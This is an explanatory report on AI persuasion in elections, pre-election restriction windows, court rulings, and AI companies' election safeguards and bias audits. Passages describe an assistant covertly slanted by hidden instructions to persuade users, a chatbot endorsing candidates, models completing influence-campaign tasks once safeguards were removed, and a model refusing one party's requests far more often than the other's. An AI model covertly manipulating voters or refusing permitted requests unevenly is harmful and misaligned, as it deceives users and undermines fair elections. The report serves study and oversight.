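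*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about any one candidate. If so, the formula misses the main harm, because someone who loses faith in the result may still vote as before.

Tadepalli looks for an effect of AI-generated advertisements on election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on these advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of the spending. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Tadepalli argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

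This is decent evidence against a large effect but weak evidence about a small one. Polls miss by several points for many reasons, and a four-point error in the other direction could easily hide a half-point gain for Republicans. The advertisements were also ordinary one-way messages that AI had made cheaper to produce. There is no particular reason to expect them to persuade better than other advertisements, so their failure is weak evidence about how well conversations with AI persuade.

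### Why some researchers are not alarmed

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, make the fullest case that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. They reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote, and concluded that politicians' own lies and broken norms mattered much more than AI. Voters already have loyalties and interests that one more message rarely changes. Messages also have to compete for attention, and tailoring them to individuals helps less than people assume.

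Their strongest evidence comes from campaigns that did reach many voters. In one experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The effect was minimal, although small differences in turnout were detectable. In another, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.

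Those results suggest that sending AI-written advertisements in bulk is unlikely to win an election. They apply less directly to a chatbot that answers a voter's own question. Simon and Altay also doubt that, outside the laboratory, repeating a claim makes people believe it, partly because the effect disappears when people distrust the source. But users of an AI assistant often trust it, and in the stealth trial they kept trusting it while it tried to persuade them.

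Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, returned to the subject after the newer experiments appeared. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he accepts that AI persuasion is real and now costs very little. He says persuasiveness is the easy part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The figures for AI texting and for recruiting people through advertisements support him on attention.

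An earlier opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* (Simon), raises the different concern that governments, parties and news organisations may damage public trust through careless use of AI, even if nobody's vote changes. Simon and Altay add that preoccupation with AI can distract from voter disenfranchisement and intimidation of election officials.

### Why small effects might be enough

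The opposing argument applies even if AI is a weak persuader, because some elections are so close that a tiny effect would reverse them. In 2020, Biden won his three closest states by about 43,000 votes combined, so about 21,500 switches in the right places would have changed who became president.

By the formula, reversing the closest recent presidential race would have taken 1.7 million conversations, assuming 1.25 switched votes per 100 conversations and no fading. That is about one conversation for every seven of the nearly 12 million people who voted in the deciding states. Advertising at the response rate from the recruitment experiment would have started about 100,000 conversations. An assistant used by half of all people seeking election information could have switched nearly 6,000 votes under the generous assumptions above, about a quarter of the number needed. A chatbot probably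 couldn't have reversed that race on its own, though it might reverse a tighter one.

There are also many elections besides presidential ones. If 400 contests had winning margins spread evenly between 0 and 40 points, on average one of them would have a margin below 0.1 points. A 0.1-point shift towards one party in every contest, far too small for anyone to notice, would reverse that result about half the time, because in the other half the party it helps would already be winning.

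A campaign would have to know beforehand which contest would be close enough to swing. If polls can miss the margin by four points, as they may have done in 2026, a race expected to be decided by 5,000 votes in an electorate of a million could end up 40,000 votes away from the forecast. A campaign that recruits voters one conversation at a time would waste most of its money on races that were never close. A company that slants its assistant everywhere pays nothing extra to reach voters in those races, which is another reason to consider it a greater threat than a campaign with a persuasive chatbot.

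The two sides are partly answering different questions. Simon and Altay ask what has moved elections so far, and the record mostly supports their view, since none of the well-documented fakes has a measured effect on votes and the Irish one could not have changed the winner. The argument from close races is about what could happen in one contest out of many. The past record is a weak test of that, because an effect large enough to reverse a very close election would usually be too small to detect in polls or results.

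## Laws and platform rules tied to the election calendar

Many lawmakers have tightened the rules for the last days or months before a vote without waiting for proof that AI has changed an election result. An election window is the fixed period before voting during which a special rule applies, such as a ban on realistic fakes of candidates or on foreign-funded political advertising.

The evidence on decay and on late fakes gives some support to temporary bans tied to the election calendar, which restrict less speech than permanent ones. But lawmakers have chosen windows ranging from three days to four months.

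| Where | Window | What the rule covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 72 hours before voting ends to 24 hours after | New AI content showing candidates or public figures, even with a label | Adopted for the October 2026 election |
| Singapore | From the formal calling of the election until polls close (18 days in 2025) | Realistic fakes of candidates in online election advertising | In force for the 2025 election |
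| Texas | 30 days | Deceptive deepfake videos meant to hurt a candidate or influence the result | Law since 2019 |
| Montana | 60 days, counted back from the start of voting | Deepfakes in election communications | Blocked in September 2026, but only for the challengers |
| Minnesota | 90 days, plus other periods | Realistic fakes shared without the person's consent to influence an election | Enforceable while lawsuits continue |
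| European Union | Three months | Advertising services for most foreign sponsors | Applies since October 2025 |
| South Korea | 90 days | Realistic AI-made sound, images or video used for campaigning | In force for the June 2026 local elections |
| California | 120 days before to 60 days after | Deceptive fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in a result | Struck down in August 2025 |

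### Ninety days in South Korea

South Korea's parliament passed a ban on deepfakes in election campaigns in December 2023. According to Open Net Korea (2025), an internet-freedom group that opposes the law, nobody may produce, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-made material that is "difficult to distinguish from reality" for campaigning from 90 days before election day. Labeling the material does not make it legal during that period. At other times campaigners may use it if they label it, according to Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes*, a news report on the 2026 local elections. Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* gives the maximum penalty as seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, about $34,000.

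The Star's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024) reports that the National Election Commission identified 129 unlawful deepfakes between 29 January and 16 February 2024, about seven a day, almost two months before the vote. Punishment has been much slower. According to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025), the first fines the commission reported under the law came in December 2025, when two people in a small city had to pay 5 million won each. A penalty imposed after the vote may deter people in later elections, but it can't undo a deepfake's effect on the election that has passed.

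The ban also covers more than lies. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* reports that the accused had posted images of presidential candidates in prison uniforms 35 times, along with ten videos in which AI-generated announcers presented partisan material as news. The fake bulletins could well have fooled people, but the prison pictures are closer to realistic political cartoons. Commission staff told internet portals and chatbot companies that content with even a slight chance of misleading voters would break the law, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. Open Net Korea filed a constitutional complaint against the ban on 1 October 2025.

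Before the June 2026 local elections, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok promised the toughest response to fakes that the law allowed (Asia Business Daily, 2026). By then, people were sharing many of the fakes in closed online groups, where officials struggled to see them. One disputed picture showed a man from behind, wearing a party jacket and carrying shopping bags through a market. He resembled Cho Kuk, a well-known candidate. It is hard to identify a false claim in such a picture, but someone still has to rule on it under the 90-day ban on realistic AI images.

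### Three days in Brazil

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) chose a far shorter window for the October 2026 general election. The judges approved it unanimously on 2 March (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). Under TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new AI-made or AI-altered content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure. The ban runs from 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours after.

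Campaigners must label AI-made material throughout the campaign, and Brazil has since 2024 banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate. In the last three days, a label no longer makes AI material lawful. The aim is to prevent a "last-minute bombshell effect", according to Showmetech's *Learn about the rules regarding the use of AI*. Justice Dias Toffoli calls the period a "technological silence" in the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (July 2026).

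Three days suits Brazil better than it would suit the United States, because Brazilians all vote on the same day. The resolution also requires platforms to take down unlawful content immediately, on their own initiative or on a judge's order. Once a court has ordered a post removed, platforms that know of the order must remove identical copies without waiting for another order. If it would be too hard for a complainant to prove that a recording is fake, the judge can require the person who published it to show that it is genuine.

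The propaganda rules don't cover messages that people send each other privately or within restricted groups, so a fake like the one in Slovakia, which spread partly by chain email, could spread that way. The window also blocks harmless material. A candidate who used AI to dub a real speech into an Indigenous language could not release the video in the last three days, even with a label. Artigo 19 (2026), the Brazilian branch of a free-speech organisation, has reservations about the window, among other parts of the new rules.

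### Singapore and Texas

In October 2024, Singapore's parliament passed a law banning fakes during election campaigns. The ban starts when the government formally calls an election, so its length depends on how long the campaign is. The official in charge of the election can order a platform to take down a fake, and a social media company that refuses can be fined up to 1 million Singapore dollars. The ban doesn't cover a fake published before the election is called, but this gap matters less where the whole campaign lasts under three weeks.

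An early Texas law, passed in 2019, made it a crime to create a deceptive deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The law covers only video, so the Slovak recording and the New Hampshire phone calls, which were both audio, would not have been crimes under it.

### What American courts have decided

In the United States, the main obstacle to election windows is the First Amendment. When a law restricts political speech because of its content, judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that no less restrictive measure would work. In most cases, states have shown a compelling reason but have not shown that less restrictive measures would fail.

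California's governor signed AB 2839 on 17 September 2024. The law applied from 120 days before an election to 60 days after, according to an order in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos and had cloned Kamala Harris's voice for one of them, sued the day it was signed. Judge John Mendez suspended the law after 15 days and struck it down in August 2025.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. He objected to how much the state's law covered and who could enforce it. Anyone who received a fake could sue, even over a republished post, and the fake only had to be "reasonably likely" to do harm. He also thought it unfair that the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that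 helped one.

Judge Mendez also considered whether accurate information can correct a fake in time. California's expert argued that fakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to counter. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts, and to the chatbot Grok. Mendez concluded that the state had not shown that such corrections would fail. His reasoning is persuasive for a fake that appears in July, but much less so for one that appears two days before the vote. The law's 120-day window covers both cases, and the state had to defend the whole window.

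A second California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deepfakes that users reported. Mendez struck that down too, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. He based the ruling on Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and by March 2026 the two sides were arguing about AB 2655 in the appeals court, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case summary kept by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

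Judges elsewhere have reasoned similarly. In January 2026, a federal judge rejected Hawaii's law because the state had not shown that teaching voters about digital media would work less well (The Washington Times, 2026). *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that in September another federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law against a political committee and its treasurer, a former legislator. The committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers. Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else.

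Minnesota's deepfake law has survived so far, but for procedural reasons. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces a court opinion that did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Kohls could not challenge it because he had labelled his video as parody, so no reasonable person would take it for real. A state legislator who had shared the video without the label could sue, but she had waited 16 months and had voted for the law herself. The judges also noted that Kohls had shown no evidence that the law discouraged anyone from sharing his work. X Corp has also challenged the law, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state has asked a judge to dismiss the case.

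Minnesota also lost some of its evidence that true speech cannot counteract deepfakes. According to the institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), one of the state's two expert statements cited an academic article that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge excluded the statement.

### Lies about how to vote

Laws against false voting information looked safer. Mendez suggested that California could ban false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. A Minnesota law barred people, within 60 days of an election, from trying to keep someone from voting by spreading information they knew to be false. But in August 2026, a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* that the state could not apply this ban to a group that says people on supervised release from prison may not vote.

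Minnesota law gives people on supervised release the vote, but the group argues that the state constitution doesn't. The judges held that the government cannot punish one side of such a dispute. They added that the state has contact details for everyone on supervised release and could instead tell them their rights. They also found the challenged law too narrow because it punished someone who told eligible voters to stay at home but not someone who told 16-year-olds that they could vote.

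A court might well treat a fake phone call giving the wrong election date differently, because the call involves no legal dispute. But the judges also reasoned that false statements about voting have never been a category of speech outside the First Amendment's protection, and that would apply to the phone call too. A state that wanted to punish the call would probably do better with a law requiring proof that someone believed the lie and lost their vote, though it could bring a case only after that had happened.

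The Minnesota law let a judge order someone to stop speaking before a trial, and according to the ruling, 60 days is so short that a temporary order "effectively becomes final". Even if the speaker eventually wins the case, the election is over by then. Speakers who ask a court for protection face the same delay. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that the Montana committee asked for an order on 17 July 2026 and received it on 16 September, 61 days later, which is one day longer than Montana's 60-day period.

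### How long a window needs to be

Anyone who knows the date a window opens can publish the day before. The table gives a rough idea of what they would gain by showing how much of an effect remains on election day if the message arrives just as the window opens. Its decay curves are the power curve for television ads from the 2000 presidential race and the one that fits the British trials of AI conversations.

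| Window | Left of a television ad's effect | Left of an AI conversation's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 43% | 68% |
| 30 days | 12% | 39% |
| 60 days | 8% | 32% |
| 90 days | 6% | 29% |
| 120 days | 5% | 27% |

Most of the benefit of a restriction window comes in the first month. Extending the window from 3 days to 30 cuts what remains of an ad's effect by about 31 percentage points. Extending it from 30 days to 120 cuts only 7 more, while quadrupling the length of the restriction. The pattern for AI conversations is similar but flatter. The later rows are uncertain because the data on effects after the first few weeks are poor.

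These curves describe arguments, and researchers have not measured how fast the effect of a political deepfake fades. The effects of new facts tend to last longer than those of new emphasis, so a voter who believes a fake might remember it for months. But if a fake appears months before the election, journalists and the target also have months to expose it. The length of a deepfake window should therefore depend more on how quickly people can expose a fake than on decay, which points to days or a couple of weeks rather than 90 or 120 days.

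Because overseas ballots go out 45 days before election day, some people in Texas can vote before the 30-day window opens. Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) avoids this by starting its window 60 days before voting begins. If voting starts 30 days before election day, the window opens 90 days before. A 2024 amendment to Minnesota's deepfake law covers the time after absentee voting starts. This approach fits the evidence best, because a ban that ran from a week or two before the first ballots until polls closed would give every voter some protection. In a state with 45 days of voting, such a ban would still restrict speech for about two months, whereas places where everyone votes on one day can manage with a much shorter one.

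Long windows can also combine to cover most of an election year. California held a primary on 2 June 2026 and a general election on 3 November. Had AB 2839 been in force, the 120-day windows before each vote would have covered about eight months of the year, and the 60 days after the primary would have filled the gap between those windows.

The length of the window matters little if nobody removes a fake in time. AB 2655 gave platforms 72 hours after a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Under that deadline, a fake like the Slovak one, which appeared two days before the vote, could have stayed up until the day after the election. The false video of Catherine Connolly in Ireland drew nearly 30,000 views in 12 hours. At that pace, it would have had about 180,000 in 72 hours, although posts usually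 spread fastest at the start. Brazil's rule that platforms must remove fakes immediately suits late fakes much better, but platforms that have no time to check will make more mistakes.

### Silence periods can block the reply

Many countries forbid all campaigning just before a vote so that people can think without pressure. Slovakia's ban lasts 48 hours, and France's covers the Saturday before a Sunday election and election day itself. These bans have some effect because persuasion decays. On the decay curve for the 2000 race, a two-day silence would halve the effect of the last permitted television ad.

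A pre-election silence rule binds parties and broadcasters, who are easy to identify, much more than it binds anonymous accounts. When a fake recording of Michal Šimečka spread during Slovakia's silence period, the people sharing it did not have to worry much about the law, but his party and the broadcasters who might have rebutted it did.

In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime to campaign on election day. Prosecutors had charged a newspaper editor over an editorial published that day. The state argued that the law protected the public from last-minute accusations that nobody had time to answer. The justices replied that people could still make accusations the day before, and that the law then made it a crime to answer them on election day. The Eighth Circuit cited the case in its Minnesota ruling. *Mills* suggests that American judges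 would be suspicious of even a one-day restriction if it stopped people from replying.

A silence period can also help the target of a late attack. In 2017, hackers released thousands of emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign on the Friday evening before the French presidential run-off. His team issued a statement minutes before the silence period began at midnight, and the electoral commission asked news organisations not to publish the contents. French media largely complied, and Macron won easily. A silence period therefore helps the target when a damaging story needs broadcasters to spread it, but hurts them when the story can spread in other ways.

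Brazil's window is better designed in this respect because it bans AI-made material rather than all campaigning, so a candidate can still record and post a genuine denial. But *Propaganda eleitoral na Internet* (2024), a summary of Brazil's previous rules, describes a ban on paid or boosted online propaganda from 48 hours before the vote. Under that ban, a party could not pay to show the denial to more people if it counted as propaganda. Lawmakers could exempt replies to a specific false claim, though somebody would have to decide quickly what counts as a reply.

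### Rules about paying for advertisements

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) governs political advertising of all kinds. In the three months before a vote, companies may provide political advertising services for that vote only to sponsors who declare that they qualify, for example as EU citizens. This restriction applies to European, national, regional and local elections and to referendums, according to Mondaq's *Transparency of political advertising rules now in force*. The rules have applied since 10 October 2025, according to *Political Advertising Regulation (PAR)*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields.

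Three months is more than enough for ordinary advertising, since the decay evidence suggests that only about 6 per cent of an ad's effect would remain. But the rule can miss covert operators. Mondaq's *New EU rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising* lists the businesses covered, which include consultancies, advertising agencies and influencers as well as platforms. A foreign operator who posts through fake accounts or runs a chatbot buys nothing from any of them. The rule also relies on the sponsor's own declaration, which a covert operator can falsify.

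Two of the largest platforms, Google and Meta, announced in November 2024 and July 2025 respectively that they would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the regulation's main rules applied. Both complained of legal uncertainty. The regulation was meant to make advertising transparent and included a three-month limit on foreign sponsors, but it led both companies to end paid political messages on their services there all year round. It did not stop late fakes such as the Connolly video, which appeared less than two weeks after the regulation took effect and spread as a shared post rather than a paid advertisement.

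In the United States, Meta has used a shorter window. Before the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections, it refused new political ads in the final week but let campaigns keep running existing ones. This prevents a surprise attack by paid ad when there is no time to check it. It doesn't reduce how much advertising voters see, and decay doesn't protect voters from an ad that is still running on election day. Like a silence period, the rule also hinders replies, because a campaign cannot buy a new ad to answer a new accusation.

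### An experiment that took the ads away

The best evidence on how much such limits matter is the 2020 experiment that Simon and Altay cite. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, describes the experiment, which they ran with Meta on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They removed political ads from the feeds of a randomly chosen part of each group for the six weeks before the presidential election.

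The researchers detected no effect on turnout, views of the candidates, political knowledge, polarisation or campaign donations, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately. The six weeks ran up to the election, so the effects of the last ads had little time to fade, which makes this a fairer test than an experiment that stops a month before the vote.

One explanation is that most of the ads were not trying to change anyone's mind. Most presidential ads went to the parties' own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so removing them would have little effect on vote choice even if persuasive advertising works. Meta was also refusing new ads in the last week, so the comparison group saw no new accusations in ads during those days. The experiment shows that also removing the remaining ads changed little, but not what a late, false ad would have done.

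The online ads had no detectable effect, but the data can't rule out a gain of up to 30 net votes for a party per extra $1,000 of advertising, counting both new voters and people who switched sides, according to a Cato Institute summary of the research. Earlier research found that television gains about 6 votes per $1,000, so online ads could be anywhere from useless to five times as cost-effective as television. At the upper limit, erasing a lead of 5,000 votes would take about $167,000. The researchers conclude that the ads had a minimal effect on politics but may have been worth buying because they were cheap.

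*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2024) tested a more drastic measure, in which people stopped using Facebook or Instagram altogether before the election. They took part less in politics, mainly online. Those who gave up Facebook knew less about general news, though they may also have believed less online misinformation. A rule that kept people off social media before a vote could therefore leave them less informed even if it reduced their belief in misinformation.

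### Slanted assistants and the calendar

Almost all of these rules cover either fake recordings and images or paid advertising. An assistant can slant its answers towards one candidate without using either, by selecting which true facts to include in written replies to users' questions. South Korea's ban, Singapore's law, the American deepfake statutes and a pause on new ads would not apply to those answers.

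Brazil is the exception. The same resolution bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending or prioritising candidates or parties, expressing an opinion about them or suggesting how to vote, even if the user asks. The companies also may not favour or disfavour anyone indirectly through automated answers. The rule has no dates attached. Artigo 19, which has reservations about the 72-hour window, lists the rules on AI as a source of election information among the improvements.

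A rule that applied only shortly before an election would cover much of the danger from a politically slanted AI assistant, since its answers matter most close to the vote. But a slant is harder to prove than a fake video. Auditors have to ask the system the same questions many times and compare how it treats each candidate, and a company that introduced the slant in the last week could remove it before they finished. A permanent rule lets auditors test for months beforehand and notice when the answers change.

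The permanent ban also has a drawback, because voters who know nothing about the candidates for a minor office may want a recommendation, and chatbots in Brazil are not allowed to give one. Voters can still ask where each candidate stands, but the choice of which positions to mention, and in what order, could itself favour someone. The resolution bans indirect favouritism without setting out a test for it, so its effect depends largely on how judges and companies interpret that phrase.

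## Protections built into chatbots and offered to voters

Few laws outside Brazil govern how a chatbot answers a voter's question, so the companies mostly set the rules themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published plans for the 2026 midterms, which *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared in June. It also reported that Meta's election statement did not mention safeguards for its chatbot, that Microsoft had not updated its 2024 commitments, and that xAI had no clear election policy, while its chatbot Grok reportedly endorsed candidates when asked.

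### Sending voters to official sources

Anthropic and OpenAI relied on Democracy Works, a non-partisan organisation that collects polling places, deadlines and registration rules from state and local officials. In April, Anthropic planned a banner linking to the organisation's voter website whenever someone asked Claude about registration or election dates. By October it had decided to have Claude answer directly from the organisation's data, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). OpenAI announced on 20 October, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that ChatGPT was using the same data. ChatGPT could also give live vote counts from the Associated Press, a news agency, after polls closed in the United States and Brazil.

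These improvements came late for some voters, because states had to send ballots overseas by 19 September.

Google was more cautious in its main product. When Bernard tried it, ordinary Google search still left AI-written text out of results about elections, although the Gemini chatbot and Google's AI search mode answered such questions. Refusing to answer avoids mistakes but doesn't inform the voter. OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss some political topics as a fault when they test for bias.

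A chatbot also needs current information, because its training data may predate a candidate's entry into the race. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of more than 600 questions about the midterms, in which two Claude models searched the web 92 and 95 per cent of the time. The test did not measure whether the models' answers were right.

### How accurate the answers were

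The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online extremism and disinformation, checked the answers of six consumer chatbots in a study of 2,400 prompts and responses. *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) summarises the study. In English, 29 per cent of answers to ordinary questions were flawed, with 16 per cent incomplete or unclear, 6 per cent out of date and 6 per cent wrong. In Spanish, 55 per cent were flawed.

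OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers in English 89 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.5 did so 84 per cent of the time. Grok 4.3 managed 66 per cent, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 64 per cent and Meta's Muse Spark 61 per cent. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late, so a voter who believed it would have missed the vote.

The study came out in September, before Claude and ChatGPT began answering from the Democracy Works data, so their answers may have improved by the time most people voted. But McQue reported the day before the election that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong.

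The chatbots handled leading questions much better than questions about exactly how to cast a ballot. When the testers asked, for example, how many non-citizens vote in Ohio without getting caught, about 90 per cent of answers refuted the false assumption and 1 or 2 per cent supported it.

### Limits on campaigns and covert operators

OpenAI refuses political advertisements on ChatGPT. It also bans campaigns from using its products to produce or distribute messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, though they may use them for translation, planning and everyday writing. Requests for pictures of election interference produce cartoons instead of realistic images. Bernard notes that OpenAI's formal usage policy was stricter than its election statement, because it banned any use for political campaigning.

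Anthropic has instead loosened its rules. In 2024 it banned all campaigning and lobbying with Claude. In 2025 it replaced the ban with narrower ones on deception and on targeting voters because, according to Anthropic's *usage policy update*, the blanket rule also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the next version dropped the rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". That version took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms, so the change will first matter in later elections. Campaigns may then be able to use Claude to find voters who lack one important fact, as the senders of the Oregon letters did with a survey.

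Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) is tougher on deception. It says state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites, and it gathers the rules against this into one section. Anthropic may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the earlier text required it to learn of one. This makes sense close to an election, when proof may arrive after the vote. But a mistaken suspension in the last week could cut off an honest campaign with no time to appeal.

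It is hard to tell how much misuse the companies miss. Anthropic found that about 0.002 per cent of American conversations in its September sample, or about 5 in 250,000, broke its election rules. But one such conversation can produce hundreds of posts, and the count includes only violations that Anthropic's analysis recognised. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but these bans were for violations of every kind. Individual cases are more informative. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts the company banned for trying to influence mainly American audiences. Their operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

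Anthropic also publishes tests of its defences. In April, two models responded appropriately to at least 99.8 per cent of 600 single prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. In simulated conversations that developed an influence operation step by step, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 94 per cent of the time. The second test is closer to how a determined operator works, since someone who fails once can try again.

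Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without human help. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks without them.

Account bans don't affect operators who run an openly available model on their own computers. A model developer's rules also don't necessarily stop another business from building a slanted assistant on its model. Velez and colleagues built their stealth assistant on a mixture of Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, so hidden instructions can be enough to make a commercial model argue for one side, at least on basic income.

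### What balance tests measure

Before releasing a model, Anthropic gives it prompts from across the political spectrum and scores how evenly it treats them. A model that defended one position at length and the opposing one in a single sentence would score badly. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95 and 96 per cent in April, and Anthropic published the questions and method so that others could repeat the test. OpenAI has run its own bias test since late 2025. Bernard found no mention of bias in Google's election statement.

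Anthropic's newer models scored 99 per cent for even-handedness in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site is run by AI, so its own small test is weak evidence about any company, but it shows why small tests are hard to interpret. It put 36 pairs of mirror-image questions, such as the same request from a Republican and from a Democrat, to several models. Two Claude models were even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs, which fits a true rate anywhere from 82 to 100 per cent, so the test had too few questions to distinguish an excellent score from a mediocre one.

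Testing is also difficult because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version of one request 7 times in 10 and the Democratic version once in 10. At those rates, a tester who asked each version only once would see no difference about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34).

Good scores are also weak evidence of fairness in contests without party labels. A model can treat left and right evenly on tax or immigration and still describe one candidate for a judgeship more warmly than the other. Tests run before release cannot detect changes the company makes afterwards.

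### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they consider most dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires one. In the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, persuasion was one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in each category and committed not to release one that still rated above medium with safeguards in place.

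OpenAI removed persuasion in the second version, published in April 2025. The company now tracks a risk only if it meets several conditions, including that it could cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of covert operations.

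This decision can be defended on the grounds that the evidence on elections does not suggest a catastrophe on that scale. But a reversed election is very hard to undo, and a framework based only on deaths and dollars cannot account for that harm. The change also made the protection less predictable, since a company can rewrite a usage rule more easily than a commitment not to release a model.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 as a critical capability level, a threshold at which the company must consider extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be likely to result. Anthropic left persuasion out of its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy on the grounds that researchers did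 not yet understand it well enough.

Even a strict threshold would not cover the most plausible threat to elections, which is that a company changes the instructions of an assistant people already use so that it leans towards one candidate. These frameworks concern how capable a model is, and an assistant doesn't need unusual abilities to favour a candidate.

### How an outside audit could detect a slant

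An outside group could catch such a change by asking an assistant the same questions every week and comparing the answers. Each question would be paired with a version that swaps the candidates' names or expresses the opposite view. Graders who don't know which assistant or week an answer came from would judge whether the two answers were equally helpful and favourable.

Suppose an assistant normally treats 95 of every 100 pairs evenly, and a slant cuts this to 90. An auditor who starts in October and compares one week with the next needs about 430 pairs in each week for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual threshold for statistical significance. An auditor who has tested for months already knows the normal rate almost exactly and needs only about 185 pairs in the week being checked.

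But a weekly test at that threshold would raise two or three false alarms a year (0.05 × 52). Accusing a company of rigging its chatbot just before an election is serious, so the auditor should use a much stricter threshold. At a threshold that allows one false alarm in 1,000 tests, the long-running audit needs about 380 pairs a week, which software can still handle.

This is one reason to test all year. Another is that companies often update their models, and an update can change the answers for innocent reasons. An auditor who has watched several updates knows how large such changes usually are. A third is that American primaries run from March into September, and local elections, often the small contests that are easiest to sway, fall throughout the year.

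The auditor would also have to test the product voters use. A company can change the hidden instructions in its consumer app without changing the version it sells to software developers, so the auditor needs ordinary accounts. These should be in different states, because a company could slant answers only where a race is close. The auditor should also keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, since a company could otherwise prepare its assistant to answer the familiar ones fairly.

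An auditor who asked only political questions would miss an assistant that slips its arguments into other subjects. If the assistant did so in 3.4 per cent of conversations, like the stealth assistant in the eight-week trial, an auditor who held 100 everyday conversations about travel, recipes and household budgets would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. A single instance would prove nothing, but a political topic that suddenly came up several times as often as it had in the spring would deserve a closer look.

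Speed matters as much as accuracy, because an auditor who takes a month to grade October's answers will publish after the election.

### Warning voters in advance

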